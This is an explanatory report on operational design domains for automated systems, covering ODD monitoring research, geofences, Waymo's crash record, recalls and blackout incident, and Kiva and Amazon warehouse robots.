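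A vehicle's position may also become unsafe when the weather changes. German learner drivers keep a gap in metres equal to half their speed in kilometres per hour, and experienced drivers leave more room in rain. An automated car that had kept the right gap for dry weather would be too close once rain began. *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer, proposes checking whether the car could still avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead braked hard, and how long it would take to restore a safe gap. The results determine whether the car can continue or has to stop.

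The last stage is the minimal risk condition, which SAE defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle may stop in its lane, pull over to the shoulder or drive back to its depot first, depending on what has gone wrong and where. A delivery robot can usually stop on the pavement, but not halfway across a road, so before it leaves the kerb it should check that conditions will hold until it reaches the other side.

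A state of "minimal risk" still carries some risk. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, object that a vehicle can protect itself by stopping and still endanger others, for example by blocking a fire engine. They suggest adding rules to address such effects. One example is requiring a vehicle to clear the traffic lanes whenever a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, regardless of the collision risk the vehicle's software calculates.

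### Detecting an exit

Koopman and Widen consider it harder for a vehicle to recognize that it has left its ODD than to stop safely afterwards. Limits on speed or air temperature are easy to monitor because a sensor can measure them directly, but other limits require software to interpret a scene. A perception system that has trouble with yellow clothing may miss a construction worker directing traffic. Software may also treat the yellow tape around an emergency scene as harmless plastic. Excluding roadworks and emergency scenes from the ODD would not help in these cases, because the vehicle would not detect that it had entered one.

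The monitor therefore has a long tail of its own. Each unusual kind of roadworks is rare in its training data, as it is in the driving software's. If both are trained on the same images, they are likely to miss the same cases.

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center measured how much an ODD monitor can help when the limits are easy to measure. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) tested software meant to stop an air taxi from landing on people. A small six-rotor aircraft took 6,993 photographs during 12 flights over an airfield, with mannequins standing in for people. The ODD allowed heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds of up to 10 metres per second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical. Some flights deliberately broke these limits by going up to 80 metres, flying at 15 metres per second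 or tilting the camera by 45 degrees.

The researchers labelled 587 randomly chosen images by hand and compared them with the software's detections.

| | All sampled images | Only images within the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Share of detections that were correct (precision) | 74% | 96% |
| Share of mannequins that the software found (recall) | 51% | 87% |

Discarding the images from outside the ODD cut the share of missed mannequins from 49% to 13%. That is a large improvement, but a system that misses one person in eight is far from safe, so staying inside an ODD does not guarantee good performance. The size of the improvement also depends on how many flights the researchers chose to make outside the ODD. Because they chose that number, the experiment does not measure how often an air taxi in service would leave its ODD.

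On the last flight, Torens and colleagues stuck three layers of clear tape over the camera lens to imitate a fault. The aircraft's height, speed and camera angle were within limits. They had also programmed a monitor to calculate four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of complexity) and the amount of visible edges. The first three were much the same with and without the tape, but the edge score was at most 0.01 in the blurred images and at least 0.1 in the others. A monitor without the edge measure would probably have missed the blur.

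EASA wants developers to monitor both the range and the distribution of a component's inputs. If nearly all the training photographs were taken from a height of 40 metres, a new one taken at 22 metres could be within the permitted range but unlike most of what the software had learned from. A monitor can reject such images, but Torens and colleagues point out that a stricter cutoff also leaves the aircraft without a working detector more often. When that happens, an air taxi has to hover, find another landing site or ask a pilot for help.

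### Situations missing from the list

Better sensors do not help with a condition that nobody thought to put in the ODD, and the range of possible conditions is wide. Besides weather and terrain, Koopman and Fratrik list map freshness, local driving customs, blue stop signs and temporary traffic rules during a hurricane evacuation. They also list things a vehicle may meet, such as funeral processions, street dining, farm animals, spilled cargo and low-flying aircraft, and events such as civilians directing traffic, people reserving parking spaces with chairs, attempted carjackings and encounters with delivery robots. They consider any such list unlikely to be complete, and ISO likewise accepts that no practical ODD will cover every condition or occurrence that a vehicle may meet.

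Omissions are especially problematic under ISO's rule for zones, because anything the author forgets to exclude is inside the ODD. For example, the delivery robot is allowed to operate during a street party in its district as long as the crowd is not dense, so the developer has in effect declared it fit for a situation that nobody considered.

Christensen and colleagues reverse this default by building the ODD from recorded data. Each recorded set of conditions becomes an anchor point. A new set of conditions x receives an affinity αᵢ(x) to each anchor, close to 1 if it is very similar and close to 0 if it is very different. The method combines them as

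α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

and counts x as inside the ODD if α(x) reaches a set threshold. With affinities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two anchors and zero to all others, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Conditions unlike anything in the records score near zero and fall outside, even if no expert ever thought of them.

An operational design domain defined from recorded data can account for unfamiliar values and combinations, such as a slope and a wet surface that never occurred together in the data. It can't account for a property that nobody measured, so someone still has to choose which properties to record. If the records contain temperature, rainfall and speed but nothing about clothing, a street full of people in yellow raincoats looks the same in them as any other street on a wet day.

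Koopman and Widen conclude that the definition of safety has to change. Traditional definitions cover a given use in a given environment and rely on a human operator to stay within it, as a pilot does by avoiding extreme weather. A vehicle with no driver has to enforce its own limits. It also has to respond acceptably when conditions push it out of its ODD without warning, such as a downpour on a day forecast to be sunny. They therefore drop the phrase "in a given environment" from their definition of a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Under that definition, a developer could no longer defend a crash by saying it happened outside the ODD.

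To meet this demand, a vehicle must respond acceptably when it encounters a flood, for example, but it need not be able to drive in one. Developers still have to account for conditions outside the ODD in their safety arguments.

An incomplete ODD can still prevent most failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that customers request a million robot deliveries. In 950,000 of them, conditions stay within the ODD and the robot fails once in 10,000 trips. In the other 50,000, bad weather takes the robot outside the ODD and it fails once in 100 trips. Without an ODD, it would fail 595 times. With one, a dispatcher uses the forecast to refuse 45,000 of the bad-weather trips. The other 5,000 start in good weather that then turns bad. If the robot detects the change on 90% of those trips and always stops safely when it does, the total falls to 100 failures.

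Even if the robot detected none of the exits, there would be only 145 failures, because the dispatcher's refusals alone prevent 450. Poor detection therefore weakens the case for an ODD much less when someone can predict the excluded conditions before the trip. The objection about missing conditions applies more strongly to the 95 failures that occur within the ODD. A street party on a dry afternoon would fall within the ODD, so neither the dispatcher nor the monitor would respond to it. Enforcing the ODD also leaves 45,000 customers without a delivery and interrupts deliveries to another 4,500. If the monitor raises a false alarm on 1% of the good trips, it causes 9,500 needless stops, about two for every real exit it catches.

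A narrow domain also makes a robot's safety easier for outsiders to check. Fraunhofer's *Autonomous Systems on a Leash* argues that restricting a system's surroundings makes it easier for developers to show that it handles everything relevant, and cites driverless metro trains and robots in safety cages as highly automated systems that already work. An inspector cannot test the claim that a robot is safe everywhere, but can simulate rain with a water spray and check that the robot stays parked when the rate exceeds 2.5 mm an hour.

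An operational design domain only works if its limits are precise. ISO requires an objective measurement for every condition but lets manufacturers set the limits. SAE's examples include systems limited to "fair weather", and Torens and colleagues specified "good weather" for their aircraft as a whole. An inspector cannot test either condition until someone defines it numerically.

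## Geofences and closed sites

Place is the easiest limit in an operational design domain to state precisely. A company can draw it on a map as a geofence, a boundary that a machine's software will not let it cross, or that marks the only area where it will operate. Companies that apply to carry passengers in driverless cars in California must give the state's utilities regulator a map of their approved domain, according to a filing by Waymo (2026).

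### How a geofence works

A car first has to determine its position. Satellite positioning can be several metres out, and worse between tall buildings, so robotaxis usually also match what their sensors detect against a stored map of kerbs, walls and poles. The fence is a polygon on the same map. The software can test whether the car is inside it by drawing a straight line outwards from the car's position and counting how often the line crosses the polygon's edge. An odd number means the car is inside.

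A rule that stops a car at a geofence boundary has to trigger before the car gets there. At 50 km/h, a car travels 7 metres during a half-second delay and another 32 metres while braking at 3 metres per second squared. If the estimate of its position could be wrong by 2 metres, the rule must trigger 41 metres before the boundary.

In normal operation the rule never triggers, because the route planner keeps the car away from the edge. The planner treats the streets as a network of junctions joined by stretches of road. It deletes every stretch outside the fence and looks for the fastest route through what remains. It must also delete any street that the car could enter but not leave, such as a one-way street whose only exit lies outside the fence. These deletions make some trips longer and others impossible.

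A company can change a geofence much faster than it can retrain a car. For instance, it can remove all freeways, or a few blocks around a fire, from the area where its cars may drive. San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) reports that officials expect Waymo to comply with temporary geofences at emergency scenes.

A geofence keeps a robot away from hazards that stay in one place, such as a steep cobbled street or a railway crossing. It does not keep out cyclists, floodwater or roadworks, which can appear inside the boundary. A closed site also has physical barriers or rules that control what else may enter. Its owner can change the robot's surroundings and enforce those changes, while a geofence only limits where the robot goes.

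### Metros and mines

Driverless metros have carried passengers since the 1980s. On a line with platform doors, the track runs in tunnels or behind fences, and a wall with doors in it separates the platform from the trains. The doors open only when a train has stopped in line with them. The signalling system keeps each train out of any stretch of track that another train occupies. The train doesn't need to distinguish pedestrians from poles, and it can respond to almost any unexpected event by stopping, because the signals will hold back the trains behind it.

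Barriers cannot prevent faults in the train itself. In June 2019, a driverless train on Yokohama's Kanazawa Seaside Line, which has platform doors, left a terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people. A broken wire had stopped the motors from receiving the signal to change direction.

Open-pit mines are harder to close off, because digging moves the roads and people still work among the driverless trucks. A central computer assigns each haul truck its route, and staff update the map as the pit changes. Human-driven vehicles carry equipment that reports their position, and site rules keep people on foot out of the trucks' area. In August 2014, a driverless truck at an iron-ore mine in Western Australia turned across the path of a human-driven water cart, and the two collided. A stronger fence would not have prevented the collision, because both vehicles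 were supposed to be on the site.

Two accidents show what can still go wrong on a closed site, but they do not give a failure rate. Even a very low failure rate for metros would be little evidence of how the same software would perform on a street, because the rate would depend on the track as well as the train.

### Waymo's crash record

A geofence limits where robotaxis can drive, but everyone else can still use the streets inside it. The largest analysis of how robotaxis perform there comes from Waymo, which runs the cars it studied. Waymo examined 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver in five metropolitan areas, up to the end of June 2026. It counted every crash in which anyone was reported injured, whoever was at fault. The cars had 0.67 of these crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. Over the full distance, they had about 180 injury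 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020.

| Area | Miles driven (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human injury crashes per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

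Waymo's crash counts come from reports it must file with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The human rates come from police records and estimates of the miles people drove in the same areas, in passenger vehicles and on surface streets only. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes, and raises the human count to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would still be about 74%.

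The comparison group is everyone who drives in those places, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That is appropriate for measuring how Waymo changes safety on today's roads, but a sober, attentive driver would be a stricter standard. The analysis does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. It also covers too few miles to give a separate result for deaths.

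The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, reached a similar result for injuries. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and finds 81% fewer injury crashes. IIHS researchers also estimated which crashes, with or without injuries, a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had these crashes 68% less often than human drivers overall, but only 35% less often in San Francisco and 4% more often in Austin, where the sample was small. The check is not fully independent because the mileage came from Waymo. Other robotaxi companies do not publish their mileage, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for them.

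Both analyses compare Waymo's cars with people driving in the same places. They show that the cars do well inside the geofence, but not how much the geofence contributes to that result. Measuring that would require running the same cars outside it.

### Failures inside the fence

Crash rates exclude incidents in which a car drives through a row of cones without a collision. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles responded by barring the company's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo said that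 the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets but continued to operate on California's surface streets.

A self-driving car relies on a lane being open, or on its own ability to notice that it is closed. The Washington Times (2026) reports that on six occasions in April, Waymo cars in the Phoenix area drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones, and that on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between lane-closure cones. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles (NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026). According to the recall report, the software may fail to recognize the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. If it puts too much weight on other hazards, a car could detect the cones and still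 drive between them.

Waymo restricted freeway driving while its engineers looked for a remedy, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*. The November incidents came after those restrictions and other corrective actions, the Department of Motor Vehicles told KQED for *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. A geofence could exclude a closure that the road authority had announced in time and marked accurately, but not a police traffic break, which officers create on the spot. During the traffic break, the car seems to have treated the patrol cars as slow traffic that it could pass.

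A flood can make a mapped road undrivable. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio drove into standing water on a flooded road at reduced speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on faster roads the cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane they could not cross. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Until engineers had a software fix, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, as The Next Web (2026) reported. In effect, Waymo further limited where and when its cars could drive. This is a sensible use of a geofence, provided that the forecast or the map identifies the flood before a car reaches it.

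School buses are harder to avoid with a geofence because they are an ordinary part of traffic in every American city. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus on 22 September 2025, then drove on before the bus's stop arm had folded back. Keeping its cars off bus routes during school hours would have closed much of any city to Waymo, including at times when many people want a ride.

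On 4 July 2026, crowds, road closures and unusual traffic after a fireworks display caused severe congestion in San Francisco. Validas, a German safety consultancy, describes social media videos whose viewers blamed Waymo's cars for adding to it. No injuries were reported, and nobody has established how much of the congestion the cars caused. If they did contribute, the faulty assumption was that traffic would follow its usual patterns. This would have been one of the easier cases to prevent, because the city knew the date and place of the fireworks and Waymo could have kept its cars off the surrounding streets that evening.

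### How one event affects a whole fleet

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). However, the cars sometimes wait for a remote assistant to confirm that they can go. This worked for the first few hours. From about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation came in much faster than usual and answers took longer, so some cars stood still at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

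In its filing to the regulator, Waymo reports that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some because of ordinary congestion. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. SFCTA counts at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve the car. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and Waymo cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. SFCTA also writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have confused the number of stops with the number of cars.

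The cars had a rule for dark signals, but the outage broke the assumption that only a few of them would need help at once. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, which cars need to reach a remote assistant, and that Waymo had begun bringing cars back at about 3 p.m. because some of its facilities had lost power.

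An average failure rate hides this kind of event. Suppose that each of 800 cars is stuck for 0.1% of the time. If they get stuck independently, there is usually one stuck car or none, and the chance that 20 are stuck at once is practically zero. The average would be the same if all 800 were stuck during a single outage of about nine hours each year and never at any other time. A city can easily cope with one stuck car, but 800 stuck at once could block its ambulances.

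Another calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly remote help can run out. Suppose ten assistants take 30 seconds over each request, so they can answer 1,200 an hour. On a normal day, each of the 800 cars asks for help once every two hours of driving. That makes 400 requests an hour, and hardly any car has to wait. In a blackout, each car asks six times as often, once every 20 minutes of driving. If all the cars kept moving, they would send 2,400 requests an hour, twice what the assistants can answer. The queue therefore grows until only 400 cars are still driving, because 400 cars send 1,200 requests an hour. The other 400 are stopped in the street, each waiting about 20 minutes, although every car is following its rule correctly.

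The real queue may have been worse than this. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a post written soon after the outage, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Remote assistants then need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles every car as a separate case. Smith also speculates that a poor method of sorting and assigning requests could have added to the delays. Waymo has not disclosed enough to test this. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives would not give the ratio of remote assistants to cars.

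Waiting for confirmation is cautious when a single car does it at a junction, but it becomes a hazard when hundreds of cars do it in the same district. Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product for driving behaviour, partly acknowledged this at the hearing by naming the system's "cautious approach" to dark intersections as one of the causes, The Voice of San Francisco reports.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Its staff can also mark a whole region as blacked out, so the cars there need to ask less often and one human decision replaces hundreds of separate answers. These changes deal with blackouts, but an earthquake could put out the traffic lights, block streets with rubble and cut communications all at once. Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that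 regulators should now require proof that robotaxis would respond properly to an earthquake.

The cars also share their software, so a fault can be present throughout a fleet before anything unusual happens in the street. The school-bus recall applied to software that Waymo released from 20 August 2025 until a new version replaced it on 5 November. During those 11 weeks, any car running it could have made the same mistake at any bus stop, whereas one human driver's misjudgment of a school bus does not spread to other drivers. Shared software also makes repairs easier, because a company can correct thousands of cars with one update.

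### What a wider fence shows

Each time Waymo opens in a new city, it tests whether its cars' performance depends on features of the earlier cities. The results for surface streets are encouraging. Human injury-crash rates vary by a factor of 3.4 across the five areas in Waymo's analysis, while its cars' rates vary by a factor of only 1.7. Los Angeles has the smallest percentage reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers, partly because people there crash much less often than in San Francisco or Atlanta.

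The reduction has also held steady as mileage has grown. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers at about 170 million miles. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) gave the same figure at 220 million miles, when the analysis first included Atlanta, and again at 271 million. Because these totals are cumulative, the reduction over the latest 100 million miles must have been about the same as over the earlier ones.

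These results come from five places that Waymo chose, none of which gets much snow. The company also offers rides in more areas than it has analysed. By November 2026 it served 13 areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

Evidence about common crashes also comes long before evidence about rare ones in a new city. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had about seven injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 56 over the same distance. That difference is far too large to be luck. The cars had no serious-injury crashes there, but human drivers would have had only about two. Even if the cars were no safer than people, there would be a 15% chance of seeing none.

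For events that affect the whole fleet, such as blackouts, floods, earthquakes and fireworks, the sample size is the number of times that kind of event has happened, not the number of miles driven. Ten million uneventful miles in a new city give no information about how the cars would behave in its first large blackout.

A new type of road changes driving conditions more than a new city does. On a freeway, traffic is faster, a car has fewer safe places to stop, and crews close lanes beside moving vehicles. Waymo extended its service to freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. Its crash analysis still excludes freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them, so the 82% figure is not evidence that the cars are safe there.

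California's utilities regulator asked whether operators should have to make a new 30-day attestation when they change their domain in certain ways, such as by adding freeways. Newcomers must make this declaration of road experience before carrying passengers. In January 2026, Waymo replied that companies already in service should be exempt because their vehicles had established their on-road experience. Three months later, its cars began driving into freeway construction zones. Experience on surface streets had not prepared them well enough, which weakens Waymo's argument. But 30 days of freeway driving might not have exposed the problem either, since the first incident in the recall came more than three months after freeway service began.

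## Purpose-built warehouses

The owner of a warehouse controls the floor, the shelves and who comes in, and can arrange all three around a machine, whereas a robotaxi company cannot control when a road crew closes a lane. Kiva Systems, a Massachusetts company founded in 2003, arranged warehouses around hundreds of mobile robots at a time. *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses* (Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz, 2008) described the design soon after the first customers had installed it. Mountz founded Kiva and the other two worked for it, so the paper's performance figures come from the seller.

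### How the Kiva system works

In the warehouses that Kiva wanted to replace, an order for two books could take four people to fill. Two pickers in different zones walked along the shelves collecting books for many customers at once. A third person put the books one by one onto a sorting machine, and a fourth gathered each customer's books into a box.

Kiva brought the shelves to the worker instead. The stock sits in pods, shelving units three feet square that are parked in the middle of the floor. A low robot called a drive unit slips under a pod, lifts it and carries it to a station at the edge of the floor, where it turns the pod if needed so that the product faces the worker. The worker takes out the product and puts it in a shipping box. The robot then parks the pod in any free space.

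To do this, the robot has to know where it is. *Optimization and Coordinated Autonomy in Mobile Fulfillment Systems* (Enright and Wurman, 2011) describes how it combines dead reckoning (estimating its position from its own movements) with cameras that look for fiducial markers (printed patterns) on the floor. With dead reckoning alone, the error grows with distance. If the error were 1% of the distance travelled, a robot would be a metre out after 100 metres. With a marker every metre to correct it, the robot would never be more than about a centimetre out.

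The floor is a grid, so the robot can plan its route with A*, a standard search method from the 1960s. For each square n that it considers, A* adds two numbers:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

g(n) is the cost of getting from the start to that square, and h(n) is an estimate of the remaining cost that is never too high. On a grid where every move costs one, a destination three squares east and four squares north is at least seven moves away, so h(n) is 7. A* keeps extending the route with the lowest g(n) + h(n) until it reaches the destination, which guarantees a lowest-cost route. The designers can also give some paths higher costs.

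A central program, the Job Manager, receives the orders and decides which station, pod and robot will handle each one. It uses rules of thumb instead of searching for the best possible plan, because there may be tens of thousands of orders and hundreds of thousands of storage bins, and nobody can predict exactly how long each worker will take. One rule is to park popular pods near the stations. Enright and Wurman compare a pod that moves every 15 minutes with one that moves every two hours. Over two hours, a good parking space saves time on eight trips for the first pod and only one for the second.

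Each part of the design removes a different kind of variation.

| Part of the system | Variation it removes |
|---|---|
| Pods of a standard design | Differences in the shape and packaging of the goods, which the robot never touches |
| Floor laid out as a grid | Differences in terrain and in the possible routes |
| Markers on the floor | Accumulated error in the robot's position |
| Central job assignment | Conflicting claims on the same pod, robot or station |
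| Stations around the edge | People walking unpredictably among the robots |
| Lights, laser pointers and barcode scanners at each station | The worker's uncertainty about which item to take and where to put it |

The lights and lasers structure the surroundings for the people rather than the robots. The worker scans every product in and out, which also reduces picking errors. Wurman and colleagues suggest that some warehouses could therefore drop the quality check after picking.

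Wurman and colleagues contrast their robots with planetary rovers and robots for search and rescue or landmine detection, which have to cope with unknown terrain and were still far from cost-effective. They say the drive units' "controlled, known environment" greatly simplified the design and made it practical. By their account, many of their AI techniques were textbook versions of well-known algorithms, and these were good enough in the habitat, to use Horswill's term, that Kiva had built.

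### What Kiva left to people

Kiva left grasping to people. A typical customer stocked 10,000 to 100,000 kinds of product, and sometimes more. The robots could carry a pod full of toothpaste the same way as a pod full of toys, but workers at the picking stations had to find the right box in a crowded bin, pull it out without disturbing the others and notice if it was broken. People also refilled the pods, and since a typical warehouse holds about three days' stock, they had to replace about a third of it every day.

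This division of labour made each worker much faster. With a short queue of pods at the station, a new pod face arrived every six seconds, so a worker could pick 600 lines an hour, where a line is one product on a customer's order. When pickers in a demonstration at a drugstore distribution centre could take more than one item from a pod, they picked nearly 700 lines an hour. The makers of the best rival systems promised peaks of 200 to 400 lines an hour per picker, and most highly automated warehouses achieved somewhat less.

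Results from customers' own sites are better evidence than demonstrations. In 2005, Kiva ran two three-month pilots. At a warehouse that supplied salespeople with sample sweets, a picker who had used a forklift filled five to six times as many orders with Kiva. The other pilot was for the office-supply company Staples, which then bought a permanent system for a warehouse in Pennsylvania. The system opened in the summer of 2006 with 30 robots and five stations, and grew to more than 150 robots working around the clock. It handled half the building's output, and its workers filled orders at more than twice the rate of colleagues using the old conveyors. A second Staples warehouse, near Denver, opened in 2007 with no conveyors, because robots carried the shipping boxes as well as the stock.

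The Pennsylvania comparison is the most useful because both systems ran in the same building, although Staples may have given Kiva the orders that suited it. The sweets warehouse had been using forklifts to collect small samples, so almost any new system would have looked good there.

In its sales case, Kiva usually projected that a system would pay for itself in one to three years. Wurman and colleagues illustrate the savings with an imaginary bookseller that ships 100,000 boxes a day. With about 200 Kiva robots, the bookseller would need 25 picking positions instead of 75. At $10 an hour, 16 hours a day and 250 days a year, it would save $2 million a year. To pay for itself in one to three years, the system would have to cost $2 million to $6 million. A smaller warehouse could start with a few robots and add more as orders grew.

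### An electrician on the floor

During one installation, an electrician had to drive a large cherry picker onto the robots' floor to reach wiring in the rafters. Kiva's staff used their software to block off a large area around it. The robots planned their routes around this keep-out zone, and the order pickers kept filling orders.

The staff closed some squares of the grid, and A* found routes through the others, as it would for any other obstruction, so no robot had to recognize a cherry picker. This is a geofence in reverse, because it marks where the robots may not go. It worked because the electrician needed permission to enter and the staff could change the map before the vehicle arrived.

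The method is clumsy when people go onto the floor several times a day. Workers used to mark out the squares where they would be, but TechCrunch reported in 2019 that Amazon, which by then owned Kiva, had given some of them an electronic vest that robots could detect from a distance. The vest makes the keep-out zone move with the person, but the system then relies on everyone wearing a working vest. Kiva's robots also had obstacle sensors at the front and back as a backup in case someone or something entered unannounced.

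### Amazon's million robots

Amazon bought Kiva in 2012 for $775 million, according to Fortune (2025). Amazon's fleet reached a million robots in 2025, across more than 300 sites. The division of labour is still largely Kiva's, with robots carrying goods and people picking them. Scott Dresser, who runs Amazon's robotics business, told Ars Technica in October 2026 that most of the robots move and carry things, and that only a few thousand are arms that can pick up a product or parcel. *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports his remarks.

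Amazon has kept adapting the robots and buildings to each other. Hercules, a later drive unit, is about 20 centimetres high, compared with about 30 for its predecessor, which leaves more room for stock above it. In 2023, a Houston warehouse introduced Sequoia, a storage system in which mobile robots bring containers of stock to a gantry that presents them to workers between mid-thigh and chest height. An arm called Sparrow then consolidates the leftover items so that full containers go back into storage. Amazon says Sequoia lets it identify and store stock up to 75% faster.

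Not every purpose-built machine has lasted. Amazon announced Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms, in October 2025. The company had stopped using the system by February 2026, according to an update to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025), but said it would keep using the underlying technology.

Robot arms do best where earlier steps have made the objects more alike. Once a book, a shirt and a bottle of detergent are in cardboard boxes, an arm can lift them all in much the same way. Amazon's Robin arm uses suction to lift packed parcels from a pile on a conveyor. In a test published in 2023, Robin succeeded in 92.28% of attempts when it chose parcels by hand-written rules, and in 93.73% when it used a model trained on past picks. Over about 1.16 million attempts with each method, Robin failed about 16,600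 fewer times with the trained model.

Those rates are lower than the 99% or more that roboticists gave Rivière and Denain for warehouse robots, but a robot that fails one attempt may still complete the job on another. If Robin tried twice and the attempts were independent, it would lift 99.6% of parcels. In practice they are not, because a parcel that is hard to grip the first time is usually still hard to grip the second.

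### Putting items into pods

The most detailed public record of a robot arm working in these warehouses is *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025). It describes a robot that Amazon built for stowing, which means putting new stock into pods, and analyses 100,000 attempts at a large working warehouse. People at Amazon stow items more than 14 billion times a year. The robot is the stowing half of Vulcan, which Amazon presented in 2025 as its first robot with a sense of touch.

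The pods' design helps with storage and transport but makes them difficult for an arm to work in. They are fabric bookcases divided into bins about a foot square, and workers pack several unrelated items into each bin. Mixing the stock makes it less likely that several stations will need the same pod at once, but it also leaves the bins cluttered and some objects hidden. Elastic bands across the front keep items from falling out while a mobile robot carries the pod. The arm has to reach past these bands, which also partly obscure the items.

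Amazon kept its pods because it already had a great many of them, along with the buildings and software that depend on them. Its engineers structured the area around the pod. A person takes each item from a tote, checks it for damage, rejects unsuitable goods such as liquids, and lays it on a conveyor with its shortest side upright. The item waits in one of 32 slots in a buffer wall. Cameras photograph the pod under bright, constant light, and software estimates how much space the robot could make in each bin and chooses a matching item. A foam disc turns the item to the correct angle. One machine hooks the elastic bands out of the way, while another pushes the bin's contents aside with a thin aluminium plank and feeds the new item in from small conveyor belts built into its gripper.

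Splitting up the job means no single machine needs the dexterity of a human hand. It also protects the goods, since the robot makes space with a metal plank of known shape instead of the item it is holding.

Human observers classified the result of each attempt.

| Outcome | Share of attempts | What has to happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Item in the bin, no fault | 85.86% | Nothing |
| Item not stowed but still in the gripper | 9.31% | The robot returns it to the buffer for another attempt |
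| Item on the floor | 3.77% | A person deals with it |
| Other fault, such as an item sticking out of the bin | 0.82% | Someone should correct it before it causes trouble |
| Item damaged | 0.24% | A person deals with it |

The robot succeeded in about 91% of attempts when there was already room in the bin, but in only 67% when it had to push other items aside. When it failed to make enough room, it could usually detect this by touch and keep hold of the item. Soft objects were harder. One soft toy in a plastic bag caught on the edge of the bin, bent downwards and slid off, and the force sensors could not detect this.

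The robot failed to clear the elastic bands fully on 4.8% of stows, which caused 19% of the dropped items, sometimes because a band catapulted an item back out. When the robot detected an overlapping band, it carried on, because 60% of those attempts still succeeded. Hudson and colleagues accept that this will have to change as Amazon installs more of the robots. Falls to the floor caused more than a quarter of the damage. Another 14% was to books, whose pages can fold back if they touch a neighbouring object on the way in, and 10% came from the gripper crushing light boxes.

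In March 2025, the robots stowed 224 items an hour and people on the same floor stowed 243. At the robots' speed and failure rates, each robot drops about ten items an hour and damages one roughly every hour and a half. One person feeds three robots, which together stow about 670 items an hour, 2.8 times what the person could stow alone. But they also drop about 30. If each dropped item takes a minute to deal with, that adds half an hour of labour, and output per hour of labour falls to 1.8 times the human rate.

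That is still a large gain, but it shows why Hudson and colleagues want to focus on reducing dropped and damaged items as the system grows. A failed attempt in which the robot keeps hold of the item only wastes time. If robots did all of Amazon's stowing and damaged 0.24% of items, they would damage around 34 million a year. Human stowers also drop and damage items, so a fair comparison would need their rates too.

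### Taking items out again

Picking is harder than stowing in one respect, because the robot has to remove a particular item, whereas a stowing robot can choose from 32 items and up to 52 bins. *Vulcan Pick*, by Park, Kulick and colleagues, describes a picking robot that worked in an Amazon warehouse about six hours each weekday from October 2024 to March 2025.

Amazon first selects the robot's tasks. Cameras elsewhere in the building already photograph the pods to track stock. Software uses these photographs to check that it can identify each item, that nothing blocks the item, that there is room to lift it over the lip of the bin, and that it has a surface a suction cup can grip. If any check fails, the order goes to a person. This is like an operational design domain applied to one item at a time.

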